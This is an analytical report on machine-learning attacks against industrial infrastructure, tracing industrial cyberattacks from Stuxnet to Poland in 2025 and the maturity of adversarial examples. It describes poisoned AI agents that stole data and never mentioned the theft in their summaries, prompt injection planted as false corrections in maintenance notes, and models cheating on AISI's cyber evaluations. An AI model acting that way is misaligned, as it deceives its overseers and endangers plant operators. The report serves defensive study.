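Pallakonda and colleagues also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data across 161 training runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and working backdoors became common at about 1,000. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, although the threshold was several times higher than 250. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved even without the trigger, which would make the tampering easier to detect.

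Safety benchmarks could not distinguish the poisoned agents from the clean ones. A monitor that inspected every action before it ran caught all the thefts and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate actions. But the thefts all used the same command, so the test does not show whether the monitor would catch thefts that used other commands.

Corruption can also spread between operators. In federated learning, several sites train one detector together. Each site trains on its own records and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them and sends the result back. No one sees another site's data, which protects secrets but also hides false records. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* simulated ten sites by dividing up records from the SWaT testbed, and let an attacker corrupt three of the sites. When the server combined the changes by simple averaging,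 the shared detector's recall on the attacker's chosen attacks fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points, and the seven honest sites also received the weakened detector.

The detector's overall F1-score did not fall, because the chosen attacks made up only a small part of the test data. An operator who checked only that score would have seen nothing wrong. Still, the loss was modest given that the attacker controlled nearly a third of the sites, and the same approach reduced the detector's performance by less than one percentage point on data from the WADI testbed.

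### Instructions in a maintenance note

Language-model assistants read technicians' notes, manuals, suppliers' data sheets and emails, many of them from outside the company. Instructions planted in any of these can affect what the model does, because it receives its instructions and its material as one stream of text and computes each next token (a word or part of a word) from the whole stream. Special tokens can mark where the user's request ends and a document begins, but the model processes these like any other tokens. Training can make the model very likely to follow the request and treat the document as material, but nothing in the calculation guarantees this.

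Better markers would not solve the whole problem, because industrial documents contain statements that an assistant ought to act on. Manuals consist largely of instructions, and a technician may note that Tuesday's level of 4.2 metres came from a faulty gauge and that the real level was 3.1 metres. A good assistant would use the corrected figure in its summary. If an attacker wrote the same note about a working gauge, the assistant could not tell from the text that the correction was false, and it can't inspect the gauge to check.

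Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, measured how often planted instructions succeed in industrial paperwork. They gave five models six tasks, such as turning sensor logs and maintenance notes into work orders, summarising the hazards of a chemical and writing quality-control reports. The planted instructions succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 attempts. The rate was 57.0 per cent when the instruction was inside a source document, as it would be in a doctored maintenance note, and 73.2 per cent when the researchers added it to the end of the request.

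The success rate depended most on which model was attacked. Three small open models, which a company might run on its own computers, followed the planted instruction in 84 to 90 per cent of attempts. GPT-4o did so in 55.8 per cent, and a Claude Sonnet model in 10.7 per cent.

The success rate also depended on the kind of instruction. Commands to ignore the original task never worked on Claude and worked 30 per cent of the time on GPT-4o. Instructions to replace a true piece of information with a false one worked 45 per cent of the time on Claude and every time on GPT-4o. For maintenance work orders, the rate across all models was 97 per cent. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction, which is the difficulty with the technician's note. Models can learn to recognise a hostile command by its wording, but nothing in the wording of a false correction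 may give it away.

These rates need some caution. The source documents were synthetic. Each of the five models generated one per task from a template, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. They counted successes by searching the output for known signs of the planted text. Four of the five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the average is weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would perform. The paper also gives the Claude model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another, and the design it describes would produce 4,500 attempts rather than 3,000. Small differences between tasks may not be real, though the large gaps between models probably are.

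Other tests count success more strictly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts an attack only if the agent carries out the attacker's intended action, which a program then verifies. It also reports how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. That second measure matters for an attacker who can submit many documents. If each attempt had a 10.7 per cent chance and the attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once with probability

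$$1 - (1 - 0.107)^{10} \approx 0.68.$$

Attempts on the same model are not really independent, since an instruction that fails once may fail every time. But a low success rate per document still gives less protection than it seems to.

### What the assistant is allowed to do

Watson and colleagues measured false text, which has no effect until a person or system acts on it. The same planted sentence can therefore have very different results at the hypothetical waterworks, depending on what the assistant is permitted to do.

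If the assistant can only summarise reports, the planner reads that the pump's bearings are fine when the technician wrote that they were noisy. The pump keeps wearing out, and the technician may well mention the noise again. If the assistant can also close work orders, nobody comes to replace the bearings, and the record shows the job as done. If it can change the controller's set point from 3 metres to 4.8, the water begins to rise within minutes, though the float switch at 4.5 metres would still stop the pump.

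An assistant for engineers falls between these cases. *PLCBench* (2026) describes systems that use language models to write and test controller programs. With such a system, a false value in a manual could end up in the code that runs the pump. An engineer would review the code first, and it would probably be tested. But if the error went unnoticed, the code would use the false value in every cycle of the control loop, with no language model involved and no further chance for anyone to question the assistant's answer.

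Requiring a person to approve each action reduces the risk only while that person is paying attention. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review an agent's actions carefully at first, then approve them automatically as correct results accumulate, and eventually read only the agent's summary, though they did not measure this. In their experiment, the poisoned agents never mentioned the theft, so a user who read only their summaries would have missed it. CISA advises against letting language models make safety decisions at all, and warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

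Permission to send a command doesn't guarantee a physical effect either. *PLCBench*, which studies language-model agents that attack industrial controllers, points out that a controller can accept a valid change without the attack succeeding. The change may have no bearing on the process, the controller's own program may overwrite it, or it may be too small to keep the process in the state the attacker wants. If the waterworks' control program resets the level to 3 metres every hour, an assistant that changes the set point once would raise the water for less than an hour.

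## How cyberattacks on industry went from demonstration to damage

Attackers have repeatedly stopped industrial equipment and have sometimes tried to destroy it. As far as is publicly known, they did so by sending harmful commands to ordinary controllers or disabling ordinary software, not by deceiving machine-learning models. Lohn treats this record as a precedent and expects attackers to exploit the weaknesses of models in the same way. How strongly the record supports that expectation depends on how often such attacks caused real damage and how much work each one took.

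### A wrecked generator and failing centrifuges

In 2006, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States wanted to show industry that a cyberattack could damage equipment as badly as a physical attack. Milder demonstrations had not held decision-makers' attention. In March 2007, they ran what became known as the Aurora test on a large diesel generator. They reconnected the generator to the grid while the two were out of step, without using malware, which put violent mechanical forces on the machine. The test damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between engine and generator, according to Control Global's *Kinetic cyberattacks damage equipment* (2025), an opinion article by the control engineer Joe Weiss.

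Weiss estimates that such damage can put equipment out of use for 9 to 18 months or longer because replacements take so long to obtain. The laboratory's attack on a generator in its own test showed that switching alone could destroy a machine, but it did not show that an outsider could get into a working power station and do the same.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged a working industrial site, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Weiss describes two forms of the attack. One changed the speed of the centrifuges to damage their rotors, and the other raised the pressure inside them while false sensor readings hid the change. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the centrifuges failed without apparent cause.

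The attackers behind Stuxnet deliberately spread the damage out to look like ordinary malfunctions, because a sudden mass failure would have prompted an investigation. Weiss writes that this went on for more than a year before anyone identified a cyberattack. It took a lot of preparation, and the attackers reportedly tested Stuxnet on many of the machines used in enrichment. As of 2020, Cary and Cebul knew of no other attack that had stayed hidden so well for so long.

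### Two blackouts in Ukraine

In December 2015, Russian attackers shut down part of Ukraine's power grid. According to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, the outage affected 250,000 people. Power returned within hours.

A year later, a unit of Russian military intelligence caused a second blackout, this time in Kyiv, with malware called CRASHOVERRIDE. Cary and Cebul call it the first known blackout caused by code, because the software itself found and attacked equipment on the power company's network. Power was out for several hours at most, and there was no lasting damage.

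The attackers only interrupted the supply, but they may have wanted lasting damage. They also tried to disrupt the grid's protection features and failed. Weiss believes they meant to destroy equipment by reconnecting it out of step, as in the Aurora test, and so cause a long outage.

### The safety system of a Saudi plant

In 2017, attackers installed malware later named Triton in the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. An error in their code made the system enter its fail-safe state and stop the plant. Without that error, Cary and Cebul write, the attackers would have gained access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage.

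Weiss gives more credit to the safety system, which had triple redundancy and automatically shut the plant down when something went wrong. Both explanations can be true, since the attackers' mistake did no harm only because the system failed safely. Weiss also says that Russian intelligence services intended to blow up the plant. Disabling a safety system makes most sense as preparation for something dangerous, but Cary and Cebul say only that damage was possible.

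The plant shut down twice. The first time, staff took it for a malfunction and restarted the plant with the malware still on an engineer's computer. They found the malware only after the second shutdown, two months later.

### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson and concludes that a single attacker was responsible. According to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026), the activity matches that of a Russia-linked group that security companies track as Static Tundra and Berserk Bear, among other names.

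The attackers disabled control devices at the wind and solar farms, and the grid companies lost remote contact with the sites. The farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

The larger heat plant serves nearly half a million customers. The attackers tried to destroy files there with wiper malware, but security software detected and blocked it. Suspicious activity at the plant went back to March, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attacker was behind all of it.

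The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces it to a private mobile-data network that the local grid company used to communicate with remote equipment. The attackers studied the plant for about a week, then stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's process-water treatment.

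Operators began restoring the controllers from backups about half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way that day, so staff first blamed a contractor's engineers. The operators' quick repair erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

### One clearly destructive attack in nine

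A disruptive attack interrupts a service, while a destructive one damages equipment or injures people. The table applies this distinction to nine attacks with a reported physical outcome, and leaves out Aurora because it was a test. Two of the cases come from Cary and Cebul. In one, the malware Havex reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown by accident while gathering information about an industrial network. In the other, attackers tried to change the chlorine level at an Israeli water treatment plant.

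| Attack | Physical outcome | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Centrifuges failed | Destructive |
| Havex, 2014 | Emergency shutdown, apparently unintended | Disruptive |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Blackout | Disruptive |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Blackout; the attempt to disrupt protection failed | Disruptive |
| Saudi plant, 2017 | Two shutdowns, apparently unintended | Disruptive |
| Israeli waterworks, 2020 | None; defenders stopped the attack | Neither |
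| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Loss of remote control; ruined control devices | Borderline |
| Larger Polish heat plant, 2025 | None; software blocked the wiper | Neither |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Disruptive |

Of the nine attacks, only Stuxnet damaged the machinery being controlled, and none is known to have injured anyone. The attack on Polish wind and solar farms is harder to classify. SecurityWeek reports that it permanently damaged some control devices, which are equipment but take much less work to replace than a turbine. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the campaign the first against Poland's energy sector with a purely destructive objective, but this describes the attackers' intent rather than the result.

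The table covers only well-known cases and omits, for example, an attack reported in 2014 that damaged a German steelworks. Some attacks may also have been mistaken for accidents, as the Saudi one was for two months and the smaller Polish one was at first. An accident can also be counted as an attack: Weiss lists ruined cooling motors at a US data centre among his Aurora events, but concedes that nobody could establish whether the switching was malicious.

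The record therefore supports a weaker version of Lohn's premise. Capable attackers have tried several times to cause physical damage, but have usually caused only interruptions lasting hours or less.

### Why preparation takes months

An attacker who has broken into a plant's network still doesn't know how to cause a particular physical effect. *PCaaD* (2021) treats this as the main problem once an attacker has access, and notes that no single source of information solves it. Each record or device in a plant gives only a partial view of the process. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) also calls understanding the process the main challenge in designing an attack.

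An attacker who wants to overflow the invented town's water tank has to find out which command runs the pump, how fast the tank fills and what the operator will do when the level rises. He may see in the archive that the level normally stays near 3 metres. But the float switch that cuts the power at 4.5 metres isn't connected to the network, so he may learn of it only when it stops the pump and his attack fails.

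Cary and Cebul report that attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting. They needed the skills of both a hacker and an industrial engineer, and much of what they learned applied only to that site. Even two factories that make the same product for the same company may have very different control systems, because their buildings, regulations and machines differ.

Mistakes during this work can reveal the attacker. Havex and, eventually, Triton came to light because they caused shutdowns. The attackers in the Polish case also made mistakes, such as failing to connect to some of the motor drives at the smaller heat plant. According to CERT Polska, this was most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete.

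Even an attacker who understands the controls correctly may fail, because he cannot remotely switch off a relief valve or other mechanical protection. He has to design an attack that causes damage without reaching the limit at which the protection acts, as Stuxnet did by causing slow wear.

### What made later attacks faster

The Kyiv attackers built CRASHOVERRIDE from separate modules, so they could add functions without rewriting the whole program. Two modules used information from the 2015 attack, and two others searched for equipment that the attackers had not identified in advance. Cary and Cebul consider this a significant step, although the attackers still had to place the search modules in the right parts of the network.

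Shared equipment also helps attackers reuse their work. Ten companies held 67 per cent of the world market for factory automation in 2019. The type of safety device attacked in Saudi Arabia was in use at 18,000 other sites, though Triton would have needed modification to work at any of them. Weiss writes that in November 2023 Iranian attackers targeted controllers made by one company, Unitronics, in several sectors of US infrastructure.

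Poland is the clearest example of how similarities between sites help attackers hit many of them at once. Attackers there hit 30 wind and solar farms in one day. Many of the farms used the same makes of control device, and CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. The attackers had also automated at least part of the work.

These shortcuts mainly help attackers cause disruption. Stopping a controller or erasing its software disables it regardless of what it controls, so an attacker can do this at many plants without understanding each one. An attacker who wants to make a turbine destroy itself has to know that turbine and its protection systems. Cary and Cebul therefore expect that attacks designed to work at many different sites may be able to disrupt but not destroy.

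### Whether AI lowers the cost of preparation

In 2020, Cary and Cebul judged that machine learning would help skilled attackers but not less sophisticated ones. They expected skilled attackers to build a model of the target plant and rehearse on it, so fewer attacks would fail. Their main evidence was an experiment in which researchers modelled a water treatment testbed using only data logged by its historian. A search program then tried random combinations of settings in the model and found 27 ways to overflow a tank. The attacks also worked on the testbed itself, which lacked the mechanical protection a real plant might have.

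To do this, an attacker still had to steal the data, write software for unfamiliar industrial equipment and install it in the right part of the network. Cary and Cebul concluded that only states already able to attack industrial systems would benefit.

By 2026, language models could carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. That year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested such models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and has 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

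| Model | The Last Ones (corporate) | Cooling Tower (industrial) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version reported in May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the others from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office-computing parts of the industrial range, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to finish that range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

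AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of a full-length run on a cyber range at roughly 85 dollars with two slightly older Claude models, so even repeated attempts are cheap.

Restricting access to the best models may delay attackers only briefly. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That comparison did not include the Chinese model Kimi K3, which later completed the corporate range in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Its developer has since released the weights.

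These results undermine part of the 2020 judgement. Weaker attackers were kept out partly because they lacked the skills to find a way through a network and write the necessary code, and models can now do much of both. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Cary and Cebul, though it is about cyberattacks in general rather than attacks on industrial plants.

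### What the simulated networks leave out

AISI gives the model network access at the start, so its results do not cover breaking in. The ranges also have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The absence of defenders matters a great deal if the attacker needs several attempts. If a model succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts and nobody is watching, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 97 per cent.

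Now suppose each failed attempt has an even chance of alerting defenders, who then lock the attacker out for good. However many attempts he plans, the chance that he ever succeeds falls to

$$\frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46.$$

If nine failures in ten alert the defenders, it falls to 0.32, barely better than a single attempt.

Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that defences still make a difference against newer AI models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 per cent on evasion tasks, almost the same as its predecessor, and 100 per cent on simulated network attacks.

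However, many industrial sites are not hardened. The substations at the Polish wind and solar farms are typically unmanned, their remote access did not require two-factor authentication, and many devices still had their factory passwords. Such sites are more like AISI's ranges than hardened targets. The same attackers failed at the larger heat plant, where software blocked the wiper.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that completes a range may therefore not have every skill the designers meant to test.

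The ranges also can't show whether a model could damage a real plant, because a simulated network has no machinery to break and a 7-step exercise is a poor substitute for months spent learning how an unfamiliar process behaves.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a destructive attack takes 30 weeks to prepare, with 8 weeks to get through the networks and 22 to understand the process. A disruptive attack takes the same 8 weeks plus 1 week to study the process. If AI cuts the time needed to get through the networks by 90 per cent, preparation for the disruptive attack falls from 9 weeks to 1.8, a reduction of 80 per cent. Preparation for the destructive attack falls from 30 weeks to 22.8, a reduction of 24 per cent.

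The little evidence that attackers have used AI in real attacks on industry also concerns the easier part of the work. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that a language model wrote the core of the wiper used against the Polish manufacturing company. The wiper overwrites files with random data, which requires no knowledge of what the company makes.

AI might shorten the 22 weeks as well. The water testbed experiment shows that a model can learn some of a plant's behaviour from its archive. An agent that can steal the archive and build the model would spare an attacker much of the work that Cary and Cebul thought only states could do. But the archive usually records the plant running within its normal limits. It may contain no example of a relief valve opening, in which case a model trained on it would have no data for predicting what happens when one does.

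## How far attacks on machine learning have matured

The attacks that blacked out parts of Ukraine and wrecked centrifuges in Iran worked through ordinary controllers and software. Attacks on machine-learning models have developed separately, mostly in laboratories. An attack method matures as it moves from demonstration to reliable use against real targets, a process the table divides into six stages.

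| Stage | What the attacker has achieved | Clearest public case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digital demonstration | An altered file deceives a model on a researcher's computer | Altered photographs, 2013 and 2014 |
| 2. Physical demonstration | An altered object or signal deceives a model through real equipment | Printed images and stickered road signs, 2016 to 2018 |
| 3. Success against a product on sale | The deception works on a system that somebody else built and sells | Tencent's test on a Tesla, 2019 |
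| 4. Criminal use | Somebody deceives a model for gain | Spam, phishing and fraud against face checks |
| 5. Disruption of infrastructure | Deceiving a model interrupts a service | None confirmed |
| 6. Destruction | Deceiving a model damages equipment or injures people | None confirmed |

MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, uses a coarser scale in ATLAS, its collection of attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Stages 4, 5 and 6 would all count as realized, so the scale doesn't distinguish an attack that gets spam past a filter from one that wrecks a turbine.

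Methods don't have to pass through the stages in order. Spammers were evading filters years before anyone altered a photograph to deceive a modern neural network, so spam filter evasion practically began at stage 4. Attacks on industrial detectors have reached stage 2. Pasikhani and colleagues, for example, deceived detectors on a physical testbed, but the detectors were research models, not commercial products. Li and colleagues' attack on a grid detector used simulated readings, so it belongs to stage 1.

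### From altered files to stickered signs

Attacks on cameras are the best documented. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces the academic study of adversarial examples against neural networks to 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues. They changed photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the network named the wrong object. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues published a one-step method for making such changes. Both groups fed the altered files straight into the model.

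A camera makes this harder because it adds noise and the light, distance and angle keep changing. In a talk, Mathis Hammel demonstrated the problem with an altered picture of a stop sign. A classifier labeled the altered file a 50 km/h speed limit with 99.9 per cent confidence. When he photographed the same picture with a smartphone, the classifier labeled it a stop sign with 97.6 per cent confidence. The same alteration also failed on a sign in a different pose. The attack depended on exact pixel values, which a camera doesn't preserve.

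Researchers have found ways round this. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and two colleagues printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that many still deceived a classifier. In work from 2017 and 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on real stop signs. Lohn's stop-sign example comes from this work.

### One pattern for many views

A car approaches a sign from perhaps 50 metres away, so a sticker that works only from one spot is of little use to an attacker. The usual solution is to search for a single change $\delta$ that does well on average over many views:

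$$\max_{\delta} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $t$ is one view of the altered sign, with its own distance, angle and lighting, and $T$ is the range of views the attacker expects. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that range. In practice, a program draws some random views, calculates how the loss changes with $\delta$ in each, averages the results, adjusts $\delta$ slightly and repeats with new views.

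In an invented example, a classifier recognises a stop sign unless a sticker lowers its score by more than 2 points. The table compares three stickers.

| Sticker | Drop at 10 m | Drop at 20 m | Drop at 30 m | Average | Average, counting at most 3 points per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.7 |

An attacker who compares A and B only from 10 metres would choose A, which fails at the other two distances. Averaging over all three views would favour B, which works at every distance. But the average would also rank C above B, although C works only at 10 metres. The attacker can avoid this by giving a view no extra credit once the model is safely deceived from that distance, as in the last column.

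Making an attack this robust also makes it more visible. Fine detail disappears at a distance, so a pattern that works from far away has to be coarse. Hammel recommends larger stickers to resist noise, but people are more likely to notice them.

An attacker who falsifies readings inside a plant's network can send exact numbers because he doesn't have to work through a camera. But the process changes, and false readings that deceive a detector while the pumps are idle may fail once the pumps start. He therefore has to find false readings that work across many operating states or recalculate them as the process runs.

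### Cars on sale

Tencent's 2019 demonstration reached stage 3. In Lohn's account, a small, inconspicuous sticker on the road made a Tesla that was driving itself swerve left. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently deceived a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. The attack method randomly varied the images during the search, for the same reason as in the example above. The paper claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

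These tests showed that a car on sale could be vulnerable, but not how common such cars were. The best evidence on that comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025. The researchers tested four car models, from model years 2023 and 2024, made by popular American-market brands. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign.

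The researchers tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a camera. They knew nothing about the models inside the cars, so they designed each sticker on two freely available models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars' models. They tried each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the same car, the attack hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred between research models.

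The published success rates were misleading in both directions. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from the attack with the lowest rate, 18.9 per cent. A product can therefore be easier to deceive than a research model, although most of the products tested were harder to deceive.

With only three attempts per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent. The consistent results across 28 combinations make such high rates unlikely in general, but a few combinations could still have them. Wang and colleagues also drove at only 5 miles an hour, on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park. They had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code, but their versions did about as well as the originals in laboratory tests, or better. They estimate that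 their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every car sold by the brands they tested, including models they did not test.

In this experiment, an attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign's symbol. The driver could still see the sign. The same deception would matter more in a car that brakes for stop signs automatically.

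### Why success in the laboratory shrinks

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason in the cars' software. Three of the four car models stored a detected sign's type and location until the car had passed that location. To test this, the researchers showed a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still registered the sign.

This memory makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose the car checks for the sign $k$ times on its approach, and the sticker deceives it at each check with probability $p$. If the checks are independent, the attacker hides the sign with probability

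$$p^k,$$

because a single detection defeats him. With $p = 0.9$ and ten checks, that is only 35 per cent. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist is in the opposite position. He needs only one success, so a fake that works 10 per cent of the time at each check succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. Successive camera images resemble one another, so real checks are not independent and the contrast would be smaller. Even so, when Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of some attacks with earlier success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent, the rates fell to 6.6 per cent or less. That was with full knowledge of the model.

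The memory can't explain every failed attack, however. The one car without it resisted all the attacks, and the car that two of the attacks deceived had it. Many of the attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly from research models to commercial ones.

Plant alarms can also be easier to trigger than to suppress, because many stay on until somebody acknowledges them. An attacker concealing a leak has to keep such an alarm silent at every check, but a single false reading is enough to set it off. Attacks that flood operators with false alarms may therefore lose less of their effectiveness between laboratory and plant than attacks that conceal something.

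Research papers have reported success rates of over 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such methods on commercial cloud services and found them less effective. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure success. Lohn adds that an attacker without a copy of the model has a good chance of causing some error but finds it harder to cause a particular one. Any wrong label on a photograph may count as success, but most wrong outputs in a waterworks would be useless to an attacker who wants to overflow a certain tank.

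Some products fail more easily than laboratory work suggests. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) describes how researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber defeated a leading antivirus product made by Cylance. They used public information to work out how its model classified files, and found that it strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless software. When they attached these sequences to 384 malicious files, the model classified 84 per cent of them as benign. Cylance disputed that the method worked universally and said it had fixed the flaw soon after learning of it.

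### Filters, face checks and language models

Criminals have been trying to get past machine-learning filters for decades, mostly with simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account, using data that a security company supplied from a deep-learning detector of phishing websites it had in operation. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to examine.

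Most of these pages differed from anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that specialists have known about for decades, and no sign that anyone had used a gradient. This is good evidence that crude changes still cause problems for modern models. But a detector that is uncertain and refers a page to an expert has not been fully deceived, and the data would not have included pages that deceived it completely.

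Facebook's spam detection shows what an attacker faces in a mature system. It has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers block bulk attempts, including attacks that rely on sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result.

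Fraudsters have deceived face checks too. In one case in ATLAS, two people in China got into a tax system from 2018 by replacing a phone's camera feed with prepared video. They collected about $77 million with false invoices. They needed to know how the phone's camera worked, but not the weights of the face-recognition model.

In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through conversation alone. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* recounts that Tay learned from its exchanges with the public, users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The users had no financial motive, so the case fits stage 4 only loosely, but it was a real attack on a product in use.

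Prompt injection has moved quickly from demonstration to attempted use, probably because it takes little technical work. In July 2025, an intruder altered Amazon's coding assistant Q so that a released version contained an instruction to delete users' files. Amazon said a mistake in the code prevented the instruction from working. The intruder had to tamper with the product, whereas someone who plants a false correction in a supplier's data sheet only has to send the document.

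Spam, malware and prompt injection have something in common that attacks on plants lack, which is that failure costs the attacker little. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike. Against a detector that stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker with 500 tries gets through at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99.$$

An attacker can't try 500 sets of false readings on a working plant without attracting attention, whereas a spammer can send 500 messages in a moment and a malware author can test 500 files against a purchased copy of an antivirus program.

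### What the case collections count

By May 2026, ATLAS held 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders, up from the 33 that MITRE listed in September 2025. A good part of this growth probably comes from more people looking for cases and writing them up, so attacks did not necessarily become 70 per cent more frequent. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies contributed more than 20 new case studies and that ATLAS now publishes updates every month.

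The total also mixes crimes with security exercises. CyberDefenders describes the cases as real attacks on real systems, but its examples include a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's staff attacked one of the company's internal models. They queried the model until they could build a copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the original approve requests for computing resources that it should have refused. CTID (2024), a research centre within MITRE, had said the case studies it added came from real attacks or realistic exercises of this kind. The total doesn't show how many cases involved both a hostile attacker and a physical process, which would be the useful number for infrastructure.

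The AI Incident Database is larger but even less specific to attacks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives its size in March 2026 as 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports. An incident can be any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, even one caused by an unintended error. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database for their 2023 paper, they found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

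### Infrastructure and the inference from history

As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed attack on infrastructure that depended on deceiving a machine-learning model, so stages 5 and 6 are empty. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, adds campaigns against American water utilities and a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which AI helped the attacker. The release summary doesn't mention deception of a victim's model in any of these attacks.

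The stages with no known attacks are only moderate evidence of safety. Of the nine well-known attacks on industry from Stuxnet to Poland, none is known to have worked by deceiving a machine-learning model. Even if the nine were a random sample, that result would be consistent with up to 28 per cent of all such attacks working this way. They are not a random sample, and few of the targets are likely to have had a model with any influence over the equipment for attackers to deceive.

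An attack on a model could also go unrecognised. A falsified demand forecast looks like an ordinary bad forecast, and staff at the smaller Polish heat plant first blamed a contractor's engineers when an attack stopped some of its controllers. Apruzzese and colleagues write that attackers may already compute gradients, but "we cannot prove it (yet)". They support more research on recognising adversarial examples after the fact.

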